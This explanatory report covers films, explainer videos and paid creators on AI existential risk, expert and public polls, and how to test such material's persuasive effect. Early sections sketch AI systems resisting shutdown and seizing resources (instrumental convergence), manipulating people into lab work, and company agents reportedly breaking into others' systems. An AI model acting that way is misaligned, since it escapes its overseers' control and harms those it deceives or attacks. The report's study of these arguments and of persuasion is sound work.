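# Documentaries, explainer videos and influencers on AI risk: the evidence on persuasion and accuracy

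## Who makes films and videos about AI risk, and why

Films, YouTube channels and social-media posts about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now a form of public advocacy with its own funders and training programmes. Much of this work concerns the claim that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, or permanently deprive humanity of power over its future. Researchers call this existential risk. Nonprofits that fear it fund documentaries and explainers (online videos that teach a subject to non-specialists). They also pay creators, people with a regular audience on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram or a podcast. AI companies and their political allies pay creators too, mostly to argue the opposite.

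### The argument, and why many experts reject it

The argument starts from AI companies' shift from selling chatbots, which answer questions, to selling agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Businesses already let agents answer email, compare insurance plans and negotiate with suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Engineers train an agent on examples and rewards instead of writing its aims line by line. They then test how it behaves, but they can't be sure what it will do in situations the tests missed.

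The next step is called instrumental convergence. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, controls more resources and keeps people from interfering, so an advanced system might pursue these things even if nobody asked it to. It would not need to hate humans to do so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two early versions of this argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that human bodies are made of useful atoms, and Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, thought a machine indifferent to people might wipe them out while pursuing something else.

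The argument also depends on such a system being capable enough to win. Its defenders point to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had raised his confidence that progress could extend into such a loop, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Some researchers fear a slower course that is much harder to film. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which humans lose influence over one social system after another, without any machine revolt.

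Two sceptics interviewed by Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* object to the argument on different grounds. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that forecasts of extinction are unscientific because they can't be disproved. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, objects to the favourite scenario, an engineered plague, because a virus works only if the right parts come together in the right order and conditions, and most attempts fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, also interviewed, answered that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. His answer assumes a system so far beyond people that the difficulty Xing describes would no longer matter, and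 the two sides mostly disagree about whether such a system is coming.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with the usual objections to worrying about AI risk. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.) About 42% agreed that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. These beliefs tended to go together, and Field describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many did not know the argument for AI risk well, and 63% had at most heard the phrase "instrumental convergence". The least worried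 were also the least familiar with the argument, which Field takes as a case for clearer communication. But this link could as easily arise because people who find the argument convincing go on to read about it. The response rate was also only 10%, so the sample may not resemble the profession.

Events in 2026 have weakened the objection that AI risk is only theoretical. Over the summer, agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. But a break-in is still very far from extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, but in the same exchange called the risk from present models low, Financial Express reported. A video that presents the break-ins as proof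 that AI could cause extinction goes further than Hubinger does.

### What experts estimate

The best-known figures come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that further progress in AI would end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers, which raise the mean but not the median. A scriptwriter can truthfully quote either figure, but the two will give audiences quite different impressions.

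Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey. He read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" point of view for granted, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies to critics that researchers saw four different wordings, and that the medians were 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is good evidence that the results don't come from researchers misreading one odd sentence, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint, because all four wordings concern extinction or something close to it.

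The survey predates almost every system that today's videos discuss, though *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses it as the human benchmark for the answers of 241 AI models. Newer surveys are far smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half expected AI's long-run effect to be good, and most thought the main dangers lay in how people would use the technology. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describes the same survey and reports that more than half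 favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. "Major risk" is much looser than "extinction", so these percentages do not show that researchers have grown more worried since 2023.

Estimates by famous individuals need even more care. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of "doom" from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that the people listed do not all mean the same thing by the word. It gives 10–20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50%. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

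People who attend events on AI risk also differ from the researchers in their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a public event at Harvard University, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, in answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. A poll of a film's opening-night audience would probably find similarly high estimates, whatever effect the film had.

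### From officials to the general public

For about a decade, the people who accepted this argument aimed it at those who build and regulate AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants meant to persuade elite institutions, and this spending supplied staff to AI labs, universities, think tanks and the US government. The move to mass audiences is recent, and its leaders give different reasons for it.

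Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, came to think that the field had plenty of research on how AI evades control but lacked people who could translate it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British nonprofit ControlAI, sees a "massive awareness gap" and says that much of the public now gets its information from creators. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, cites political support from figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who have endorsed a shared list of AI demands. Another reason is that the public ranks existential risk last among possible AI worries, behind job losses and damage to human relationships, according to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans.

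Some people in the wider field criticise the change of audience. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing camps has polarised policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### Documentaries, explainers and paid partnerships

Most films and videos about AI risk take one of three formats. For a funder, the practical difference between them is whose audience the work reaches and who decides its content.

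A documentary is a film, usually feature-length, shown in cinemas, on television or on streaming services, and its director normally has the final say. *The AI Doc* (2026) is the main recent example. The Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit, has long experience with documentaries. Its co-founder Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, was a central voice in *The Social Dilemma*, the 2020 film about social media. The organisation also runs its own podcast.

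The producer of an explainer channel or podcast builds an audience over years and is responsible for every episode. Robert Miles, a British presenter, has explained AI safety research on YouTube for most of a decade. Rational Animations turns essays and stories about AI and the long-term future into cartoons. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, has recently moved from industry news to stories about how a superhuman AI might take over.

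In a paid partnership, an outside group pays an established creator for a post, video or episode to reach an audience that trusts the creator. ControlAI is the clearest case. Videos on its own channel drew thousands of views, while a single paid collaboration drew more than a million. It also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme, *SciShow*, although Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill everyone. A sponsor can therefore reach a creator's viewers without persuading the creator. FLI combines formats, and has funded 30 projects since it opened a "digital media accelerator" in 2025. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, trains working creators for eight weeks and requires that 60% of what they publish during the programme deal with AI's effects on society.

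The industry side is organised around elections. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump back super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money. These super PACs describe AI safety advocates as "doomers" who hold back American progress. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, started another super PAC and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI.

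### What the public already thinks

If Miotti's awareness gap means people have not heard worries about AI, it is hard to find in the polls. Hendrix collected five national US polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% said AI was moving too fast or companies should slow down or stop. Wording probably accounts for much of the spread. Quinnipiac University gave respondents the options of stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one of these. A CBS News and YouGov poll a week earlier had no such condition and got 55%.

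Poll questions about an AI pause also vary. The progressive polling firm Data for Progress found that 68% of likely US voters favoured a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. In the same month, the firm Public First asked people in six countries, including the United States, to choose between a pause and continued work on more powerful models with large benefits for humanity. Support for the pause did not exceed 51% in any country, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Advocates who quote the 68% figure should know that support was lower when the question included the strongest argument against a pause.

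Fear of extinction is also common. In the Public First poll, between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country called the destruction of humanity by AI nearly inevitable or a substantial or moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Both polls began in mid-September, days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that made headlines, so concern may have been at a peak.

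AI nevertheless has low salience, the pollsters' term for how much people care about an issue compared with others. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, placing it eleventh of sixteen issues, compared with 84% for the economy. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in July to name the country's most important problem in their own words, fewer than 0.5% mentioned computers or technology. That was before the September warnings, and by November AI data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But opposition to nearby data centres has more to do with their demands on local resources than with human extinction.

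An older study suggests why people can accept the danger of AI and still give it low priority. In 2023, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons of those who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, while 23% said that AI would not cause extinction.

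### Four terms for reading the evidence

A randomised experiment, in which chance decides who sees a film, can test whether the film changes any of this. Suppose a funder recruits 2,000 adults and a computer picks 1,000 at random to watch a ten-minute explainer about AI risk. The other 1,000, the control group, watch a ten-minute video about gardening. Everyone then rates their concern about AI from 0 to 10. The control group averages 5.0 and the explainer's viewers average 5.5. Both groups were exposed to the same news, so it cannot explain the half-point gap, and with groups this large, luck is unlikely to explain it either.

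To compare that gap with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary around the average. If the standard deviation here is 2.5, the effect size (d) is 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2, which by convention counts as small.

Now suppose that 34% of the control group and 42% of the viewers marked 6 or higher. The difference is 8 percentage points. A press release could also report the explainer's effect as a 24% increase in the number of concerned people, since 8 is about 24% of 34, which would make it sound three times as large. The same choice comes up in ordinary polling. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported for Gallup that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen seven percentage points in a year, to 27%. That is a 35% increase from the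 previous year's 20%.

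## Deciding what to measure and designing the test

In the gardening example, the explainer's viewers ended up half a point more concerned than the control group. A funder who sees only that figure can't tell whether the viewers learned anything true, want a new law or will act on their concern. A test should record five outcomes separately.

| Outcome | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | True or false: engineers write an AI agent's goals into it line by line. |
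| Estimated likelihood | What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power by 2100? |
| Concern | How worried are you about that, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely)? |
| Support for a policy | Would you support or oppose a law requiring government approval before a company releases its most powerful AI models? |
| Action | Here is a message to your representative about AI. Do you want to send it now? (The researchers record whether the person sends it.) |

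Survey questions often combine several judgments. For example, 59% of Americans accepted a 2023 statement that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority and that the danger belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed why, many objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and some who dismissed extinction still wanted careful monitoring of AI. A "no" could therefore reflect a view about likelihood, priorities or just the wording.

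The same comments are a good source of knowledge questions. Some respondents thought AI can only do what people program it to do, or that it can't hurt anyone without a physical body. A film can correct such beliefs, and a true-or-false question can test whether it did.

### Alarm and understanding

Suppose a viewer puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% before a film and 40% after it. The same increase could occur because she learned how engineers train agents and why tests can miss dangerous behaviour, or because she responded to the music and a famous scientist's worried face, without being able to explain any of the argument.

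A researcher also can't mark that answer right or wrong, because nobody knows the true probability and experts disagree widely. The closest thing to a standard is the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and by that standard the film made her estimate worse. Someone who thinks those researchers are complacent would say 40% is nearer the truth, and it may be, but a survey of viewers can't settle that. A rise in estimated likelihood is evidence of persuasion, but it doesn't show whether the viewer understands more.

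A calibration measure can answer it. Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and the evidence, and researchers can test it on statements that do have checkable answers. Participants say how likely each statement is to be true, from 0 to 100%. The set needs alarming and reassuring statements, with true and false ones of each kind:

- In 2026, agents operated by AI companies broke into other organisations' systems. (alarming, true)
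- In the 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher thought extinction from AI more likely than not. (alarming, false)
- Some leading AI scientists put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. (reassuring, true)
- An AI agent can do only what its programmers wrote into it. (reassuring, false)

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% throughout scores 0.25. A viewer who was only frightened by the film will believe anything alarming, so she gives 90% to the first two statements and 10% to the others. Two of her answers are nearly right and two are badly wrong, so she scores 0.41, worse than the person who knew nothing. A viewer who understood the film gives 90% to the true statements and 10% to the false ones,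 and scores 0.01. Both viewers may have raised their estimate of extinction to 40% and marked their concern as 8, so those two measures would not distinguish them.

A real questionnaire would need more than four statements, perhaps twenty, and would be easy to rig. A sensible precaution is to have someone who fears AI and someone who doesn't agree on the correct answers before the test begins.

### Running the test

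The work starts with a registered plan, a dated public document that fixes the questions, the groups, the reasons for excluding participants and the main comparison before the researchers collect any data. Five outcomes and four age groups make twenty comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one will look like a real effect by chance. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, shows how specific a plan can be. Its researchers expected a stronger effect on people who knew little about the subject, and they registered the exact points on a seven-point scale that would count as "little".

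In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on campaign advertisements and found similarly small effects nearly everywhere. If journals had printed only the statistically significant results, they note, readers would have seen one big failure in May, then one big success and two other failures in October, and theorists would have tried to explain the pattern.

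Next, survey software assigns each participant at random to the film or to something else, and it should record how it did so. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed tests by the company Swayable in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Swayable sometimes added or removed an advertisement partway through an experiment, which changed people's chances of landing in each group, so the researchers discarded all data collected after the change.

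The control group watches an unrelated video of about the same length. Coppock and colleagues used a car-insurance advertisement, and Swayable used public-service films on subjects such as smoking or texting while driving. It also helps to ask people afterwards what they saw. In the experiments that used the car-insurance advertisement, 92–95% of those assigned to campaign advertisements recalled seeing one, compared with 2–4% of the control group, so the researchers could be confident that participants had watched the videos they were assigned.

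Both groups answer the questions before and after their video. Researchers used to avoid this because they feared the first round would distort the second. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies and found that asking beforehand gave similar results with much greater precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested 13,163 people and found that asking beforehand shrank the measured effects by about 20%, which makes the estimates conservative. They still recommend it in most cases because the gain in precision outweighs this loss. Leaving a long gap between the two rounds made little difference, so a short survey is enough.

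Showing both videos to the same people, in random order, doubles the data, but it is a bad idea for a film meant to change minds because the film's effect can carry over into the second round. Suppose the film raises concern by half a point and the effect lasts all afternoon. People who saw the film first are still half a point up when they finish the gardening video, so the two groups score the same in the second round. Averaging the rounds gives a quarter of a point, half the true effect. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the error is always half the difference in carry-over between the two orders. They support the design where researchers have good reason to expect equal carry-over. They also warn against relying on a statistical test to detect unequal carry-over, because that test has less statistical power than the test for the effect itself.

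After a month or more, the researchers ask everyone, including the control group, the same questions again. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), who measured how real campaign advertisements affected votes, describe an emerging consensus that this kind of persuasion fades quickly. However, Albertson and Lawrence (2009), in *After the Credits Roll*, found lasting effects on attitudes from a public-television series, though not from a Fox News programme, according to Good Authority's *The long term effects and non effects*. The same article raises the question of whether surveys taken days or even a few weeks later can measure long-term effects, which is a reason to wait at least a month.

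Finally, the test should record something people do. Researchers can give every participant a dollar and let them donate any of it to charities on a list that includes organizations on both sides of the AI debate. Or they can give each person an individual link to a newsletter and count who signs up. Few people will act, so these measures need large groups. Detecting a rise in sign-ups from 2% to 4% takes nearly 1,200 people per group.

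### How much persuasion is normal

Political advertising is the best benchmark for how much a professionally made video changes opinion, because researchers have tested so many advertisements in the same way. Coppock and colleagues tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects were similar for attacking and praising advertisements, and for Democrats and Republicans.

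Hewitt and colleagues had a much larger archive, with 146 experiments for Democratic or left-leaning campaigns that tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement shifted voting intention, measured right after viewing, by 2.3 points in the 2018 contests below the presidency, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 contests and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. When voters are evenly split, a yes-or-no choice has a standard deviation of 50 points, so these shifts are effect sizes of about 0.02 to 0.05. The researchers expect much smaller effects when people see the advertisements in ordinary life.

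There is some reason to expect AI explainers to have larger effects than these campaign advertisements. Explainers are far longer, and the archive leaves out advertisements about issues. Most voters also have firm views on presidential candidates already, and the advertisements had larger effects in the lesser contests, where voters probably knew less about the candidates. But a producer who reports d = 0.2 is claiming an effect at least four times that of the average campaign advertisement, and a funder should examine the study's design closely before believing it.

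The archive also supports testing each video. Advertisements often did 50% better or worse than average, but the features that consultants and academics believe matter, such as negativity, testimonials and new facts, predicted very little of the difference. Features that seemed to work in 2018 did not work in 2020. In the researchers' simulations, campaigns did best when they spent more than 10% of their media budget on experiments.

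### How many people the test needs

The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, start from the standard formula for comparing two groups, which in terms of effect size is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, so if the film has no effect, the test will wrongly find one one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets 80% power, so if the film has an effect of size d, the test will detect it four times in five. The 2 accounts for sampling error in both groups' averages. Before rounding, the top number is 15.68, which gives 392 people per group for d = 0.2 and 1,568 for d = 0.1. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, suggests memorising 16 instead and points out that detecting an effect half as large takes four times the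 sample.

Measuring people's views before they watch reduces the sample a study needs. Much of the variation in their later answers existed before they watched, and a researcher who knows each person's earlier answer can adjust for it. Borm and colleagues show that this multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the answers before and after.

| Effect size (d) | No pre-measure | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.8 |
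|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 294 | 200 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 1,176 | 800 | 564 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 4,704 | 3,199 | 2,258 |

This saving requires a regression that includes each person's first answer as a variable. Subtracting the first answer from the second saves less, and at r = 0.5 it saves nothing.

The table slightly overstates the benefit of asking beforehand, because it ignores the 20% shrinkage that Jordan and colleagues found. If asking beforehand turns a true effect of 0.2 into a measured 0.16, the test needs 312 people per group at r = 0.7, which is still fewer than the 392 needed without a pre-measure. At r = 0.5 it needs 459, so a pre-measure reduces the sample needed only when r is above 0.6. In the experiments most like a film test, where one group saw the message and another didn't, a pre-measure cut the margin of error by 31–48%, which corresponds to correlations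 of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. Asking first should therefore reduce the number of people needed when the test measures opinions that people already hold, but it may not when they form their opinions on the spot. The calculation also assumes that the extra questions don't drive participants away. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the standard advice makes the same assumption.

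A test with too few participants can also lead to an overestimate of a film's effect. With 392 people per group and no pre-measure, only a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations or more will be statistically significant. If the film's true effect is 0.05, like the stronger advertising results, any significant rise will be at least about 2.8 times the true effect. An advocacy group that runs ten such tests and publicises only the one with a significant rise will mislead its donors, even if it falsifies nothing.

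### Testing what happens when people can choose

People in a survey experiment watch a film because the researchers pay them to. To measure a film's effect on people who could have watched something else, researchers use an encouragement design. They encourage a random half of a large sample to watch, with an invitation, a reminder or a free ticket, and leave the other half alone. Early evaluations of *Sesame Street* worked this way. Researchers encouraged some parents to have their children watch, and those children made more progress in letter recognition and numerical skills than the others.

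Suppose 10,000 people receive an invitation to stream a documentary about AI and 10,000 don't. Of those invited, 30% watch it, and 5% of the others find it on their own and watch it. A month later, 42% of the invited group support a licensing law for advanced AI, compared with 40% of the rest. The invitation led an extra 25% of people to watch, so the 2-point difference in support must come from them. Dividing 2 by 0.25 gives an effect of 8 points on those people.

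People who choose a documentary about AI differ from people who don't, so comparing viewers with non-viewers directly can mislead. The division avoids that comparison but relies on three assumptions. The first is that the invitations were assigned at random. The second, the exclusion restriction, is that the invitation affects support only by getting people to watch. This fails if the invitation itself says that AI could kill everyone. The error can be large. If the invitation alone raised support by half a point among the 75% whose viewing it didn't change, the true effect on the other 25% would be 6.5 points instead of 8. The third assumption is that the invitation puts nobody off watching. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, calls people who are put off "defiers". Chaisemartin (2014)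 warns that encouragement can create them. Someone might plan to see the film, for example, and then decide not to because a campaign group told them to watch it. The design also needs accurate records of who watched, so streaming logs are better than asking people what they remember.

Even when all this holds, the 8-point estimate applies only to people who watched because they were invited. The 5% who would have watched anyway may respond quite differently, and the test can't show how the film would affect the 70% who ignored the invitation.

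The other weakness is low precision. Even with a sample of 20,000, the 95% confidence interval in this example, the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from about 2.5 to 13.5 points. Hartman and Huang (2023) note in *Improving precision through design and analysis in experiments with noncompliance* that these estimates become especially noisy when few people comply. If everyone in one group watched and nobody in the other did, about 600 people per group would be enough to detect an 8-point effect. If the push gets only a quarter of people to watch, the test needs sixteen times as many. A stronger push is therefore worth paying for, as long as it doesn't carry the film's message.

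### How tests go wrong

Demand effects occur when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. The typical sign is a jump in answers that echo the film's wording, with no change in knowledge or behaviour. Researchers can hide the subject among unrelated questions, as Jordan and colleagues did with questions about American football, and can ask at the end what participants thought the study was for. *The As-If Machine* used an extra control group. Its main participants spent about six minutes co-writing a personal story in which cuts to science funding delayed their medical care. Another group read a moving account of a girl cured of cancer, also designed to win support for science, and a third co-wrote something with no policy content. Readers of the cancer story could also guess the study's purpose, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain any advantage the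 personal story had over it. Evaluators of a film about AI risk could use a persuasive article on the subject as the same kind of control.

The finding that asking beforehand shrinks effects is somewhat reassuring on this point. Repeating a question makes a study's purpose more obvious, so if participants' eagerness to please were the main problem, the effects should have grown.

Self-selected audiences are a more common problem, because a film's own premiere is the easiest place to hand out questionnaires. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard event, but the attendees had chosen to come to a talk on the subject, and there was no control group. A starting figure far from the general public's, or from the researchers' 5%, is a sign of this problem. The change may be real for that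 audience, but it is little evidence of how the people a funder wants to reach would respond.

Uneven drop-out between groups can make a film seem persuasive when it changed nobody's mind. Suppose 1,000 people are assigned to a film, half of them sceptics who average 3 on the concern scale and half worriers who average 7. The film changes no one's views, but it annoys 200 of the sceptics, who close the window. The remaining 800 average 5.5, while the control group, which lost nobody, averages 5.0. The film seems to have produced the same half-point gap as the explainer. The remedy is to ask the final questions of everyone assigned to the film, including those who stopped watching, and to report how many people each group lost. In the 2016 advertising experiments, 42% of people failed to finish the survey, but Coppock and colleagues found no reliable difference in drop-out between the groups.

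"No opinion" answers cause a less obvious version of the same problem. In the 2018 Swayable surveys, people who had not seen a campaign advertisement chose "no opinion" more often than those who had, and dropping those answers from the analysis may have biased the results. A film about an unfamiliar risk will give some viewers their first opinion on it, so the plan should specify beforehand how to count people who have none.

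A survey can't detect a film's effect if viewers' answers were already near the top of the scale. After the Harvard event, 96% of respondents agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, and a second talk could hardly have raised that. The general public's answers are also near the top on some questions, such as the Quinnipiac question on which 77% favoured a slowdown or a stop. A small pilot survey will show whether a question has this problem. Questions that involve a trade-off work better, such as asking people to rank AI against the economy and health care or to choose between a pause and the benefits of faster progress.

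Evaluators with a stake in the answer can mislead without lying. An advocacy group that tests its own film, for example, can choose the flattering question, the sympathetic sample and the "24% increase". The signs are a missing plan, a missing control group and a report that gives results for only some of the questions. Even the advertising benchmark has a mild version of this problem, since several of Hewitt's co-authors founded Swayable or worked there, and their conclusion that campaigns should spend more on experiments is good for Swayable's business. But they analysed every eligible test the company had run, successful or not, under an agreement that let them publish whatever they found. A funder can ask an outside evaluator for the same terms, and should sign them before anyone has seen the results.

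## What direct tests of AI risk material have found

Researchers have tested articles, talks and a few videos about AI risk, and most report that people were more worried afterward. Few of these tests provide strong evidence. Several had no control group, most used text instead of video, and none surveyed people again after the day they saw the material.

### Surveys before and after

The test most relevant to film-makers used real news items and online videos. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) describes ten online surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks. In each survey, 50 American or Dutch participants all saw the same item, such as a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking and AI or a video of Elon Musk's warnings. Before and after seeing it, they listed the three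 events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the percentage chance that AI would do so. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it higher. The share who did so ranged from 26% to 64% across the surveys and averaged 40%. The average estimated chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The awareness percentages are rough because each group was small. The 95% margin of error for a share p among n people is

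1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin of error for 40% of 50 people is 13.6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 27% or 53%. Two groups of that size must differ by about 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if all ten items worked equally well, chance would produce a gap of about 21 points between the best and the worst. The actual gap was 38 points, so some items probably worked better than others, or some groups were easier to persuade. The order of the items in the middle is unreliable.

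The scoring rule is a bigger problem. It counted people who moved AI down their list, or dropped it, as "no effect", just like people who gave the same answer twice. Suppose 100 people watch a video that does nothing, and half of them answer slightly differently the second time because they were guessing. About 25 would move AI up their list and 25 would move it down. The average would stay the same, but under this rule the video would have raised awareness in 25% of viewers. A control group would show the same 25%, which the researcher could subtract. Without one, there is no way to tell how much of the 40% is this kind of noise.

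The list question could also record change in only one direction for most people, since only 6.9% named AI the first time and the other 93% could only start naming it or continue not to. And someone who has just watched a clip about AI and extinction will think of AI when asked, minutes later, to name causes of extinction, whether or not she believed the clip.

The rise in the average estimate from 13.5% to 20.3% is better evidence, because an average also counts the people whose estimates fell. With 500 participants, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, and a few minutes was too short for news to have caused it. The questionnaire itself could still account for part of the rise, since some people will repeat a claim they have just read. A control group that read about another danger, such as asteroids, would have shown how much people raise their estimates of any danger a researcher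 presents to them.

Georgiadis also reports that videos did better than articles, by 4.8%. The videos differed from the articles in speaker, argument and length, so this is weak evidence about the effect of format. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A reader who commented on the study's summary warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

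In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans in seven groups of 50, and reported the results in *AI X-risk in the News*. Average estimates of the chance of extinction rose by between 4 and 11 points, and concern on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. The largest rise in extinction estimates followed an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade better, since CNN's item raised awareness in 48% of its group and Fox News's two items in only about 30%. That gap is within the margin of error for two groups of 50. The Fox News video also raised extinction estimates about as much as the article from *The Economist*.

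### The Harvard talk

The survey at Harvard had a much more unusual audience. One evening in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares wrote the paper about the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped evaluate his own talk.

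About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Kestin and Soares calculate that these data are 3,734 times more likely if the event pushed people upwards than if changes in either direction were equally likely. Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the shift, but politeness towards a speaker who was still in the room could produce the same pattern. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and point out that the survey was anonymous.

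Drop-out may have inflated the rise, but it probably didn't create it. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The rise would have disappeared only if those 40 had gone down by an average of about 14 points.

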